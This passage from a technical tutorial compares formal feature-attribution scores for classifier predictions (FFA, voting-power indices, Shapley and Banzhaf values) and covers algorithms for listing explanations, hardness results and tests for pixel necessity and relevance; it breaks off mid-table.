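The same formula works with CXps in place of AXps. The CXps of the five-pixel row are {p1}, {p2, p3} and {p2, p4}, so the scores become 2/3 for p2, 1/3 each for p1, p3 and p4, and 0 for p5. p1 now ranks below p2, even though every AXp contains p1.

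This happens because a CXp has no superfluous pixels. Since {p1} is a CXp, no other CXp can contain p1, because its other pixels would be superfluous. In general, a pixel that occurs in every AXp occurs in exactly one CXp, and its score is 1 divided by the number of CXps. Each additional CXp lowers that score, even though the pixel can still change the class alone. Pixel p2 can't change the class alone, but it can together with either p3 or p4, and each combination counts as a separate CXp.

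Weighting by size helps only a little, giving p1 and p2 the same score of 1/3. If the classifier also required p5 to be white whenever it relied on p3 and p4, there would be a fourth CXp, {p2, p5}, and p1 would again score lower than p2, with 1/4 against 3/8. *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same classifier without p5 to prove that neither FFA nor weighted FFA always ranks the pixels in the same order for both lists.

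This matters in practice because some published maps count CXps. *Efficient Contrastive Explanations on Demand* (Izza and Marques-Silva, 2024) maps MNIST digits and GTSRB traffic signs using up to 100 CXps per image, and calls this score FFA too. For one speed-limit sign, the CXps averaged 59 pixels each and overlapped so heavily that only 160 pixels scored above zero. On a map made from 100 CXps, a pixel that could change the class by itself would score 0.01 and look almost irrelevant. The sign probably had no such pixel, since epsilon was only 0.8% for that network, but the risk grows with epsilon. A map's caption should therefore state which kind of explanation the map counts.

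CXps may also be worth counting. Holding p1 white blocks one of the three minimal ways of changing the answer, while holding p2 white blocks two. Neither pixel is sufficient alone, so a test of sufficiency gives the same result for both. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva, 2025) builds a score called AxFi on this idea. One version works like weighted FFA, but divides points among the pixels of each CXp, with more points for CXps that cover more inputs with a different class.

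Huang and colleagues compared AxFi's top five features with those of weighted FFA on ten tabular datasets, none of them images. Their measure of agreement gives most weight to the top places and reaches 0.97 when the two lists are identical. Average agreement ranged from 0.08 on a wine dataset to 0.79 on one about software defects. The choice of list can therefore change which features look most important, although AxFi's extra weights also contribute to the difference.

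### When one pixel is enough by itself

Counting AXps has a similar weakness. Suppose a prediction's only AXps are one single pixel and every pair that takes one pixel from each of two groups of ten. There are 100 such pairs, so the prediction has 101 AXps. The single pixel occurs in one of them and scores 1/101, or about 0.01. Each pixel in the two groups occurs in ten and scores 10/101, or about 0.1. The single pixel gets the lowest score of all the relevant pixels, even though it is the only one that guarantees the class by itself.

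The lone pixel's score also depends on the size of the groups. With groups of *k* pixels, the score is 1/(*k*² + 1), so it shrinks as the groups grow, even though the pixel's effect on the class stays the same.

Weighting by size does not solve this. It halves each group pixel's score to 5/101, which is still five times the lone pixel's score. Even with groups of three, the lone pixel ranks last, scoring 1/10 against 3/20 for each group pixel.

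*A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) calls FFA an "unbiased" measure of the influence of input features. FFA is unbiased in the sense that it treats all AXps alike, but a region with many interchangeable pixels adds more AXps to the count. Neighbouring pixels often carry nearly the same information, so an FFA map may well give a large, uniform area more colour than a small detail that determines the class.

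Counting CXps gives the opposite result here. Changing the class requires changing the lone pixel and every pixel in one of the groups, so there are two CXps, each with 11 pixels. The lone pixel is in both and scores 1, while each group pixel is in one and scores 1/2.

The duality explains the reversal. A pixel that can change the class by itself is in every AXp but only one CXp, and the opposite holds for a pixel that can guarantee the class by itself. Each way of counting therefore gives one kind of pixel the top score and can give the other a very low score.

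### Scores from voting theory

Political scientists have long faced a similar problem in measuring each voter's power when many different combinations of votes can pass a motion. We can treat the pixels as voters. A set of held pixels "wins" if it is sufficient, so the AXps are the minimal winning coalitions. Pixel p1 has a veto, because no set can win without it.

Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, borrow two measures of voting power and one measure of causal responsibility:

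- The **Holler-Packel index** is the number of AXps that contain the pixel. The five-pixel scores are 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0.
- The **Deegan-Packel index** adds up 1/|*X*| over the AXps *X* that contain the pixel. The scores are 5/6, 1/2, 1/3, 1/3 and 0.
- The **responsibility index** is 1 divided by the size of the smallest AXp that contains the pixel, or 0 if there is none. The scores are 1/2, 1/2, 1/3, 1/3 and 0.

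FFA is the Holler-Packel index divided by the number of AXps, and weighted FFA is the Deegan-Packel index divided by the same number. The two research teams arrived at these scores independently. The division does not affect the ranking of pixels within one image.

#### The axioms behind the indices

Biradar and colleagues justify each index by proving that no other score computed from the AXps satisfies a certain list of axioms. For the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices, the list has four entries:

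- **Minimal monotonicity:** a pixel's score can't fall when it keeps all its AXps and gains more. If its AXps are the same in two predictions, so is its score.
- **Symmetry:** renumbering the pixels does not change their scores.
- **Null feature:** a pixel in no AXp scores 0.
- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to a stated total.

The proof starts with a prediction that has only one AXp. By symmetry, the pixels in it share the total equally. If there are several AXps, monotonicity gives any pixel missing from at least one of them the same score as in a prediction that has only the AXps containing that pixel. That prediction has fewer AXps, so the score is already known from an earlier step. The pixels that are in every AXp then share the rest of the total.

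The two indices differ only in what the scores must add up to. For Holler-Packel, the total is the combined size of all the AXps, and for Deegan-Packel, it is the number of AXps. An earlier paper with similar axioms, *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens* (2021), calls the Holler-Packel total "not intuitively obvious". The theorems therefore help someone choose between the indices only if they already have a reason to prefer one total.

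Biradar and colleagues prove that no score can satisfy the other three axioms and always total 1, although 1 would be the natural choice. With a total of 1, if the only AXp is {1, 2}, symmetry gives each of its pixels 1/2. If another prediction has the AXps {1, 2} and {3, 4}, monotonicity requires pixels 1 and 2 to keep their 1/2, and pixels 3 and 4 get 1/2 by the same argument, so the total is 2.

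Weighted FFA scores add up to 1, so weighted FFA must break one of the axioms, which is monotonicity between predictions. In the proof's example, pixel 1's score drops from 1/2 to 1/4 although its AXp has not changed. Plain FFA also breaks this axiom, with the score dropping from 1 to 1/2. A pixel may therefore score lower in one image than in another only because the first image has more AXps that don't include it.

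#### What speaks for each index

Biradar and colleagues use a loan application to show why the size of an explanation matters. The applicant's credit score alone is enough for the model to approve the loan. So is their bank balance alone, and so are age and purpose together. They argue that credit score matters more than age because it is sufficient alone. But the Holler-Packel index gives all four features the same score, since each is in one AXp. Deegan-Packel and responsibility both give credit score twice as much as age.

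Létoffé and colleagues give a sharper example with the AXps {1}, {2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4, 5, 7}. Feature 1 has an FFA of 1/3, while features 2 to 5 each have 2/3. Weighting corrects the order by giving feature 1 a score of 1/3 and features 2 to 5 a score of 2/15 each. Létoffé and colleagues say that simple cases where the Deegan-Packel index clearly fails are harder to find, but the lone pixel with two groups of three is such a case.

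Under the Holler-Packel index, a pixel in more AXps never scores lower than a pixel in fewer. Deegan-Packel does not guarantee this because it takes the size of each AXp into account. Either Holler-Packel or FFA suits someone who wants each score to be a plain frequency.

Under the axioms for responsibility, a pixel's score depends only on the size of the smallest AXp containing it, so large numbers of similar AXps can't inflate the score. A pixel that forms the only AXp by itself scores 1. When several relevant pixels are merged into one, the merged pixel never scores more than the sum of their scores. In the 101-explanation example, the lone pixel scores 1 and each pixel in the group scores 1/2.

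But responsibility doesn't depend on how many AXps a pixel is in. It gives p1 and p2 the same score, even though "yes" is possible without p2 and impossible without p1. Létoffé and colleagues describe a prediction with eleven AXps. One is {1, 8}, and the other ten each combine feature 2 with two of the features 3 to 7. Responsibility ranks feature 1 above feature 2, even though feature 2 is in ten of the eleven AXps.

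Ties are also common with responsibility. Biradar and colleagues built a model that classifies most defendants by race but uses two made-up features for the few whose records look unusual. Responsibility ranked race first in 92% of cases and each made-up feature first in 60%, so race tied for first with each of them in at least half the cases. Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel both ranked race first in 84.5% of cases and each made-up feature first in 15.7%. On a heat map, responsibility's ties would probably appear as a few large areas of uniform colour.

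### Shapley and Banzhaf values

The best-known measures of voting power use all winning sets, not only the minimal ones. A pixel is *critical* to a sufficient set if the guarantee fails without it. Every pixel in an AXp is critical, but a larger sufficient set may include pixels that are not.

For the Shapley value, imagine holding the pixels one at a time in random order until the held set becomes sufficient. The value is the chance that a given pixel is the one that completes it. For an image of *m* pixels,

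$$\mathrm{Sh}(i) = \sum_{S:\ i \text{ critical to } S} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(m-|S|)!}{m!}$$

The five pixels have 120 possible orders. Pixel p1 completes the set in 70 of them, p2 in 30, p3 and p4 in 10 each, and p5 in none, so their Shapley values are 7/12, 1/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 0.

The Banzhaf value ignores order and gives every set the same weight:

$$\mathrm{Bz}(i) = \frac{|\{S:\ i \text{ critical to } S\}|}{2^{m-1}}$$

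Each of the five pixels belongs to 16 sets. Pixel p1 is critical to 10 of these, p2 to 6, p3 and p4 to 2 each, and p5 to none, which gives values of 5/8, 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 0. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, describe the difference between the two values as a difference in assumptions about which coalitions are likely or relevant. Nothing about images clearly favours one assumption over the other.

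The table compares the scores on the five-pixel row and in the 101-explanation example.

| Score | p1 | p2 | p3 and p4, each | p5 | Lone pixel | Each group pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFA | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.099 |
| Weighted FFA | 5/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| FFA over CXps | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley | 7/12 | 1/4 | 1/12 | 0 | 0.134 | 0.043 |
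| Banzhaf | 5/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |

Only the Shapley and Banzhaf values rank p1 strictly first in one example and the lone pixel first in the other. The Shapley value also works in the case where responsibility fails, scoring feature 2 at 0.36 and feature 1 at 0.19.

Létoffé and colleagues prove that both values are the same whether computed from AXps or CXps. Suppose that holding pixel *i* completes a sufficient set. The remaining free pixels cannot change the class while *i* is held, but they can if *i* is freed too. So *i* also completes a set that can change the class. Every case of one kind corresponds to a case of the other kind with the same weight, so the totals are equal.

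This result means that if the deletion procedure that produces a mask tests the pixels in random order with a complete verifier, a pixel's Shapley value is the chance that it is the first one the procedure has to hold fixed.

Létoffé and colleagues hold that any such score must be non-zero exactly when the pixel is relevant and must not change when the classes are renamed. All the scores in the table meet both requirements. Shapley values also add up to 1 over the pixels, while Banzhaf values have no fixed total and can become tiny when there are many pixels.

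Their comparison also lists FFA, weighted FFA and responsibility as lacking symmetry, which requires interchangeable features to get equal scores. However, the counterexample doesn't define winning as being sufficient. Under that definition, interchangeable features occur in matching AXps, so all three methods give them equal scores.

Biradar and colleagues leave the Shapley value out of their framework because its calculation needs sets other than AXps. But a set is sufficient exactly when it contains an AXp, so a complete list of AXps does determine the Shapley values. They are hard to compute because the sum can run over exponentially many sufficient sets. Even for voting games in which each voter has a fixed weight, computing Shapley values exactly is #P-complete, so there is probably no efficient method. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva,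 2026) still bases its recommended score on Shapley values and logical sufficiency. The popular tool SHAP also uses Shapley values, but it scores a set of features by the model's average output instead of by whether the set is sufficient.

Létoffé's 2024 paper suggests a coverage score as a possible middle ground. A pixel's score is the share of all possible images that match the original on every pixel of at least one AXp containing that pixel. On the five-pixel row, the scores are 5/16, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8 and 0, the same order as the Shapley value. For black-and-white images in the 101-explanation example, the lone pixel scores 1/2 and each group pixel scores very slightly less, so the order is right but the colours would look identical.

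### Grouping pixels before scoring

A program can reduce the work by holding or freeing a patch of pixels as one unit, but this also changes the scores. If p3 and p4 form one patch, the AXps become {p1, p2} and {p1, patch}. The Shapley value of p2 falls from 1/4 to 1/6, although the classifier is the same, while its FFA stays at 1/2. Naudot and colleagues warn that scores from different groupings are not comparable, because each grouping defines a new game.

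Grouping can also reduce the distortion from interchangeable pixels. If each group of ten in the 101-explanation example becomes a patch, the only two AXps left are the lone pixel and the pair of patches. The lone pixel and each patch then have an FFA of 1/2, while their weighted FFAs are 1/2 for the lone pixel and 1/4 for each patch. Anyone who groups pixels should choose the patches before computing the scores and show their borders on the map.

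The Shapley value is the best choice when there are few enough units to sum over all the sets, because it gives high scores to both kinds of decisive pixel. For a full-size image, the sum is usually too large to compute, and FFA is easier to compute and explain. A second map that counts CXps is then worth printing, because a pixel that guarantees the class by itself would stand out there even if it is nearly invisible on the FFA map.

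## Estimating the scores when explanations cannot all be listed

For most images, a program can't list every AXp needed for an exact FFA, so it stops early and scores the pixels from the AXps it has found. The quality of this estimate depends heavily on how the program searches.

### The listing algorithm

The usual method adapts MARCO, an algorithm for finding contradictions in sets of constraints. We assume that the class is not *c*, then add a statement of each pixel's value, such as "p1 is white". Together, these statements contradict the assumption. An AXp is a minimal group of pixel statements that is enough to contradict it, and a CXp is a minimal group whose removal resolves the contradiction.

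The version that Yu and colleagues use searches for CXps and collects AXps along the way. Each round has four steps:

1. The program picks a candidate, which is a minimal set of pixels that hits every AXp found so far and is not yet on the list of CXps.
2. The verifier checks whether changing only the candidate's pixels can change the class.
3. If it can, the candidate is a CXp and the program records it.
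4. If it can't, all the other pixels together form a sufficient set. The program shrinks this set to an AXp with the deletion procedure and records the AXp.

When no candidates remain, both lists are complete. The table shows a run on the all-white row of five pixels, with deletion from left to right.

| Round | Candidate | Can changing it give a "no"? | New explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no pixels | no | AXp {p1, p3, p4} |
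| 2 | p1 | yes | CXp {p1} |
| 3 | p3 | no | AXp {p1, p2} |
| 4 | p2, p3 | yes | CXp {p2, p3} |
| 5 | p2, p4 | yes | CXp {p2, p4} |
| 6 | none left | | |

After round 1, the estimated FFA is 1 for p3 and p4 and 0 for p2, although all three should score 1/2. The estimates are exact from round 3 on, but the program needs the remaining rounds to confirm that no AXp is missing.

Every round produces a new explanation. In step 4, the AXp found can't be a known one because it contains none of the candidate's pixels, and every known AXp contains at least one. In step 3, the candidate needs no shrinking because any smaller set inside it would contain no pixels from some known AXp, and holding that AXp's pixels fixed guarantees the class.

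The candidates come from a SAT solver, which looks for yes-or-no assignments that satisfy a list of logical conditions. Each known AXp adds the condition that the candidate must include at least one of that AXp's pixels, and each known CXp adds the condition that it must leave out at least one of that CXp's pixels.

The program can also swap the roles and search for AXps. Each candidate is a minimal set that hits every known CXp, and the verifier checks whether it is sufficient. If it isn't, the program shrinks the set of pixels outside the candidate to a new CXp. On the five-pixel row, one run finds {p2, p4}, {p1}, {p1, p2}, {p2, p3} and {p1, p3, p4}, in that order. The second AXp, {p1, p3, p4}, comes last, so the FFA estimates are wrong until the fifth round.

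### Why exact scores are hard to compute

A pixel's FFA is above zero exactly when the pixel is relevant, so any program that computes exact scores also decides relevance. Yu and colleagues use this link to show that exact scores are hard to compute. To decide relevance, a program must search for an AXp that contains the pixel, and to confirm each AXp, it must check that a statement holds for every allowed image. Even if the program could do each check instantly, the search over sets would probably still take exponential time in the worst case. This is true even for classifiers that return "yes" when any condition on a list holds, as the five-pixel classifier does.

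Listing the CXps and deriving the scores from them may not avoid the search. The CXps determine the AXps by duality, but a short list of CXps can correspond to a very long list of AXps. For example, if the CXps are 20 separate pairs of pixels, each AXp contains one pixel from each pair, so there are over a million AXps.

*Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* proves that computing FFA from a complete list of CXps is #P-hard, even if every CXp has only two pixels. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check. The proof treats pixels as points and each two-pixel CXp as a line between two points. An AXp must include a pixel from every CXp, so it is a minimal vertex cover, which is a set of points that touches every line and has no superfluous members. Counting the minimal vertex covers of a graph is known to be #P-complete.

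We still have to show that a program for FFA could do this counting. We start with a graph that has an unknown number *N* of minimal vertex covers and add a new pixel *q* with a line to every existing pixel.

- A cover that contains *q* already touches all the new lines, so the rest of it must be one of the original *N* covers.
- A cover that leaves out *q* must contain every other pixel, so there is only one.

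The new graph therefore has *N* + 1 minimal covers, of which *N* contain *q*, and

$$\mathrm{FFA}(q) = \frac{N}{N+1}$$

If the FFA of *q* were 0.999, *N* would be 999. The paper's proof is longer and contains a counting error. It joins two copies of the graph through one pixel and undercounts the covers that include this pixel. If the graph is a chain of three pixels and the joining pixel is at one end, the proof's formula gives two such covers, but there are four. The theorem still holds, as the shorter construction shows.

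Both hardness results concern the worst case. A particular image may have few AXps, and then the listing algorithm can finish quickly.

### Searching for CXps first, then for AXps

FFA counts AXps, but a program gets a better early estimate by searching for CXps. Each candidate CXp must include at least one pixel from every AXp found so far. At the start there are few AXps, so the candidates are small and changing their pixels rarely changes the class. Each failed candidate gives a new AXp that leaves out at least one pixel of every earlier AXp, so the early AXps are varied. A direct search for AXps first has to collect many CXps, and the AXps it then finds tend to resemble each other.

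The advantage doesn't last. As the list of AXps grows, more candidates turn out to be CXps and fewer lead to new AXps. A direct search for AXps also usually completes the list much sooner. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*, which appeared at the SAT conference in 2024, combines the two by starting with CXps and switching to AXps when either of these conditions holds:

- The last 50 AXps are on average at least twice as large as the last 50 CXps.
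- The newest CXp is within one pixel of the average size of the last 50.

The first condition matters because, when the CXps are small, the sufficient set left over from a failed candidate is nearly the whole image, and shrinking it takes almost one check per pixel. The second condition is meant to detect when the AXps found so far are varied enough for the CXps to have settled at a similar size. This test is rough, because a single CXp can be close to the average by chance. The program keeps both lists when it switches, so it loses no work.

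#### The experiments

The researchers tested the method on 75 predictions, 15 from each of five datasets. Three contain images: MNIST digits to classify as 1 or 3, MNIST digits to classify as 1 or 7, and chest X-rays with or without pneumonia. The other two contain news headlines and tweets. The models were boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Exact scores were too hard to compute at full size, so the researchers shrank the images from 28 × 28 pixels to 10 × 10.

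The table gives the average number of explanations per prediction and the average time to complete the list.

| Dataset | AXps | CXps | AXp search | CXp search | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 or 3 | 15,781 | 17,158 | 156 min | 246 min | 166 min |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 4,028 | 3,559 | 47 min | 124 min | 49 min |
| Chest X-rays | 8,803 | 6,149 | 33 min | 139 min | 34 min |
| Headlines | 12,542 | 488 | 11 min | 557 min | 16 min |
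| Tweets | 22,853 | 4,792 | 24 min | 544 min | 27 min |

The choice of target affects the running time, and the AXp search finished about 50 times faster than the CXp search. Both go through the same number of rounds, since each round adds one explanation, but the CXp search has to shrink a large set for each of the 12,542 AXps, whereas the AXp search has to do so only for each of the 488 CXps.

To compare the estimates, the researchers measured time for each prediction as a percentage of how long the slowest of the three methods took to finish. On average, the CXp search had the smaller total error for the first 2% of that time, and the AXp search did afterwards. For the ranking of features, the AXp search became the better one at about 1%. The switching method changed target after 107 seconds on average, or 0.55% of the time, and its results stayed close to those of whichever search was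 better at that point. On the headlines, however, the AXp search ranked the features better from the start.

Switching adds little time and is a sensible default when it is unclear whether the program will have time to finish. If the goal is the exact score, a pure AXp search is slightly faster on all five datasets. The experiments don't show how large the error is after, say, ten minutes on a new image, because the paper rescales time and error separately for each prediction. In the hardest case, an exact map of 100 pixels took over two and a half hours on average, and the slowest single prediction took about eight hours.

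### Neural networks

Each check on a neural network takes much more computing time than on a boosted tree, so listing every explanation is even less feasible. Izza and Marques-Silva stopped at 100 CXps per image. They used a small convolutional network for GTSRB traffic signs, with an epsilon of 0.8%, and a fully connected network for MNIST, with an epsilon of 8%. The average time per image was 253 seconds for GTSRB and 7,133 seconds (about two hours) for MNIST.

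Their algorithm also follows MARCO, but its candidates need not be minimal. The SAT solver divides the pixels into a held group and a free group. If changing the free pixels can change the class, the program shrinks the free group to a CXp. Otherwise, it shrinks the held group to an AXp. The search finds both kinds of explanation, but the published maps count only the CXps, so they do not estimate FFA over AXps.

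Izza and Marques-Silva see the heavy overlap between the CXps of the speed-limit sign described earlier as an advantage, because it gives a compact map with high scores for the relevant pixels. But some of the overlap may come from the search, because the program shrinks every set in an order based on pixel sensitivity and so tends to keep the same pixels. The total number of CXps for the sign is unknown, so the map could look quite different with a longer list.

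More recent work on neural networks has focused on computing a single explanation faster. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* uses simplified versions of the network and refines them as needed, and *FAME* computes its bounds on graphics processors. De Palma and colleagues reuse results from one check in the next. This might suit a listing algorithm well because many of its checks are similar, but they test it only on single explanations. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* does list all AXps and CXps, and reports that its method scales well. But it explains finite automata, simple machines that read a word one character at a time, and checking these takes far less computation than checking a network.

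A faster method for finding single explanations would speed up step 4 of the listing algorithm. FAME averages six seconds per explanation on a small convolutional MNIST network, so 100 would take about ten minutes. But FAME's sets can contain superfluous pixels, so a pixel that is in no AXp could receive a score above zero. Shrinking each set to a true AXp avoids this but takes several times as long. If the verifier times out in step 2, the candidate goes on neither list, and the program can no longer establish that its lists are complete.

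### Why a partial list is biased

The listing algorithm doesn't draw AXps at random, so we can't calculate a margin of error as we would for an opinion poll. The SAT solver determines which candidates come first, the pixel order determines which AXp each sufficient set shrinks to, and every new AXp depends on the ones before it. No general bound on the resulting error is known.

Counting the AXps found so far gives almost no information about the missing ones. Suppose a pixel is in 90 of the first 100 AXps, so its estimated FFA is 0.9. If the image has 15,781 AXps, the average for the first MNIST task above, the other 15,681 could all contain the pixel or all leave it out. The true score could therefore be anywhere from 0.006 to 0.999. Real scores are unlikely to be at these extremes, but the partial list does not rule them out.

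Running the deletion procedure many times in random pixel orders gives biased estimates of FFA, and more runs reduce the random error but not the bias. On the five-pixel row, the procedure finds {p1, p2} in two thirds of the runs and {p1, p3, p4} in one third. Counting these results would give p2 a score of 2/3 and p3 and p4 a score of 1/3 each, although all three have an FFA of 1/2. In the example with 101 AXps, the procedure returns the single-pixel AXp in 13% of random orders, although it is only one of the 101.

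The Shapley value is easier to sample. As explained earlier, it is the chance that a pixel is the first one the deletion procedure has to hold when the order is random. Running the procedure on independent random orders therefore gives an unbiased estimate with an ordinary margin of error. Each run can stop at the first held pixel, which a binary search finds in about ten checks for 784 pixels.

The number of runs needed depends on how many units share the total score of 1. If an MNIST image is divided into 49 patches of 4 × 4 pixels, the average Shapley value is about 0.02. After 1,000 runs, or about 6,000 checks, the estimate for a patch with that value has a standard error of about 0.004. Scoring single pixels with the same relative precision would take about 16 times as many runs. The verifier must settle every check, because time-outs would bias the estimate.

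### When to stop

The scores are guaranteed to be exact only if the search continues until no candidates remain. This is worth attempting on small images or with a few dozen patches. On larger images, searching for CXps and counting the AXps that come with them is the better choice if only a few minutes are available. With more time, the switching method is better.

A map's stability is weak evidence of its accuracy. When a list has 1,000 AXps, ten more can change a score by at most 0.01, even if the first 1,000 all came from a small part of the search space. A better test is to compare the maps each time the list doubles, for example at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 AXps. Half the list is then new, so any score can change by up to 0.5. If no score changes by more than one step of the colour scale over two doublings, it is reasonable to stop.

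A second run with a different pixel order and a different random seed for the SAT solver can expose errors that this test misses. If a pixel scores 0.3 in one run and 0.5 in the other, at least one of the scores is wrong by 0.1 or more. A large disagreement is a clear reason to continue the runs or use larger patches. The scores can also agree and still be wrong, because both runs may find the same kind of AXp too often.

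The caption of an estimated map should give the number of explanations counted, their kind, the search target, the time limit and whether the list is complete. If there was a second run, the largest difference between the two maps is also worth reporting, since it is often the only available measure of error.

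## Telling necessary pixels from merely relevant ones

The two ends of the FFA scale have exact meanings that the scores in between do not. A pixel is necessary if it is in every AXp of the prediction, and relevant if it is in at least one. All other pixels are irrelevant. Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, write this with set operations on the collection $\mathbb{A}$ of all AXps:

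$$\text{necessary} = \bigcap_{X \in \mathbb{A}} X \qquad\qquad \text{relevant} = \bigcup_{X \in \mathbb{A}} X$$

A necessary pixel therefore has an FFA of 1, a relevant pixel has an FFA above 0, and an irrelevant pixel has an FFA of 0. Necessary pixels are also relevant, so "merely relevant" means that a pixel is in some AXps but not all. Research on causal explanations uses "necessary" in a different sense.

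### Two equivalences

A pixel *i* is necessary exactly when changing it alone can change the class. The proof looks at the set of all pixels except *i*:

- If this set is sufficient, it contains an AXp. That AXp leaves out *i*, so *i* is not necessary.
- If some AXp leaves out *i*, adding all the other pixels except *i* can't break its guarantee. The set of all pixels except *i* is then sufficient.

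So *i* is necessary exactly when the other pixels together are not sufficient. This means some allowed value of *i* changes the class, so {*i*} is a CXp. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) proves the same result and notes that necessity is a strong condition.

As the duality implies, a pixel is relevant exactly when it is in some CXp. To prove this directly, suppose *i* is in an AXp *X*. Changing the pixels outside *X* can't change the class, but changing them along with *i* can. The pixels outside *X* together with *i* therefore contain a CXp, which must include *i*. Conversely, if *i* is in a CXp *Y*, the pixels outside *Y* are not sufficient, but adding *i* makes them sufficient. The enlarged set therefore contains an AXp, which must include *i*.

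The table applies both results to the all-white row.

| Pixel | FFA | Answer if it alone turns black | CXps that contain it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1 | "no" | {p1} | necessary |
| p2 | 1/2 | "yes" | {p2, p3}, {p2, p4} | merely relevant |
| p3 | 1/2 | "yes" | {p2, p3} | merely relevant |
| p4 | 1/2 | "yes" | {p2, p4} | merely relevant |
| p5 | 0 | "yes" | none | irrelevant |

### Testing for necessity

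The first equivalence gives a test that takes one verifier query per pixel. Each query checks whether the class can change when that pixel varies within the allowed changes and all the others stay fixed. Because only one pixel varies, bound propagation gives fairly narrow ranges, so time-outs should be rarer than when a program computes a mask, which involves varying hundreds of pixels together.

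The program only has to test the pixels in the first AXp it finds, because a necessary pixel is in every AXp. With a mask of 181 pixels, 181 queries are enough.

Capdevielle and Cifuentes point out that the test needs no verifier if a feature has few possible values, because the program can run the classifier on each one. An 8-bit grey pixel has 255 other values, so testing all 784 pixels takes 199,920 runs of the classifier. With an epsilon of 5%, each pixel has at most 24 other values, and the total falls to at most 18,816.

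This shortcut of running the network on whole brightness levels can confirm that a pixel is necessary, but it can't show that it is unnecessary if the verifier treats brightness as continuous, as most do. The class could change at a value between two of the 256 levels. Models built from decision trees don't have this problem because they only compare each pixel with fixed thresholds, so testing one value from each interval between thresholds is enough. Colour pixels have about 16.8 million possible values each, so a verifier is the better choice for them unless epsilon is very small.

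### Testing for relevance

Relevance is harder to test because a pixel may matter only in combination with others, and the program has to find the right combination. But a positive answer is easy to check. Pixel *t* is relevant if a set *X* containing *t* is sufficient and *X* without *t* is not. This is because *X* contains an AXp, and if that AXp left out *t*, *X* without *t* would be sufficient too. Huang, Cooper and colleagues use this result to confirm relevance with two queries. *X* can contain any number of superfluous pixels. For example, the set {p1, p3, p4, p5} confirms that p3 is relevant even though p5 has no effect.

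When VeriX's deletion procedure tests a pixel, the pixels it hasn't freed form a sufficient set. A counterexample shows that this set is not sufficient without the tested pixel, so that pixel is relevant, even if other checks timed out or the program stopped halfway.

FaVeX's yellow pixels have this guarantee only if their counterexamples leave every blue pixel at its original value.

#### Searching for a set

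If no such set is known for a pixel, the program has to search for one. Huang, Cooper and colleagues give an algorithm in which a SAT solver proposes sets that contain the target pixel:

1. If the proposed set is not sufficient, later sets must include at least one pixel from outside it.
2. If the set is sufficient but would not be without the target, the target is relevant and the search ends.
3. If the set is sufficient even without the target, later sets must leave out at least one of its other pixels.
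4. If no sets remain, the target is irrelevant.

The table shows a search for p5 in the five-pixel example.

| Proposed set | Sufficient? | Sufficient without p5? | Rule for later sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| p2, p3, p4, p5 | no | | include p1 |
| p1, p3, p5 | no | | include p2 or p4 |
| p1, p4, p5 | no | | include p2 or p3 |
| p1, p2, p5 | yes | yes | leave out p1 or p2 |
| p1, p3, p4, p5 | yes | yes | leave out p1, p3 or p4 |
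| none left | | | |

The "include" rules correspond to the three CXps, and the "leave out" rules correspond to the two AXps. The search must always produce all five before it can declare a pixel irrelevant. An AXp shares a pixel with every CXp and contains no other sufficient set, so it satisfies every rule except its own. Until that rule exists, the solver can propose the AXp plus the target pixel. The same argument applies to each CXp and the set of pixels outside it.

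Proving irrelevance this way therefore takes at least one round for each AXp and each CXp, while a search for a relevant pixel can succeed on the first try. The paper's worked example appears to fall short of this minimum. Its classifier returns 1 when at least two of three inputs are 1, and it ignores a fourth input. There are three AXps and three CXps, so showing that the fourth input is irrelevant takes at least six rounds, but the printed search ends after five. Its last round adds an "include" rule for a set that is in fact sufficient, though the final answer is still correct.

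#### How hard the search is

For neural networks, deciding whether a pixel is relevant is among the hardest problems in a complexity class called $\Sigma_2^P$. Problems in this class involve deciding whether some choice works in every case. Here the choice is a set of pixels, and the cases are all the allowed images. Computer scientists widely believe that the hardest of these problems are harder than NP-complete ones. Marques-Silva lists the same hardness result for random forests and boosted trees. For a single decision tree, Capdevielle and Cifuentes show that the time needed grows only with the number of features and the square of the tree's size.

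Huang, Cooper and colleagues timed relevance tests on two types of model, neither of them an image classifier. The first was a type of logic circuit with 183 to 513 inputs, for which one SAT query can do the whole search. Tests averaged 0.5 to 23 seconds, depending on the dataset, and the slowest took nearly 16 minutes. The second was a network whose output never falls when an input rises. On five small tabular datasets, the algorithm above averaged 1.4 to 8.3 seconds, and running the network took at least 97% of that time.

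These networks are much easier to check than ordinary ones. To find out whether a set is sufficient, the program only has to run the network twice, with the free inputs at their lowest values and then at their highest. An ordinary image network needs a verifier query, which can take minutes.

*Solving Explainability Queries with Quantification* (Huang, Izza and Marques-Silva, 2023) extends the approach to any classifier that a program can translate into logic. On random forests, its method was orders of magnitude faster than general solvers for formulas of this "some choice, every case" type. Testing every pixel this way is probably infeasible for a neural network on full-size images, so anyone making a heat map will usually have to rely on the explanations they have already computed.

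### What a partial list proves

A list of AXps can be enough to classify many pixels long before it is complete. The table applies if the list has at least one entry and every entry is a true AXp.

| Score from the partial list | What it proves | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the pixel is relevant | whether it is necessary |
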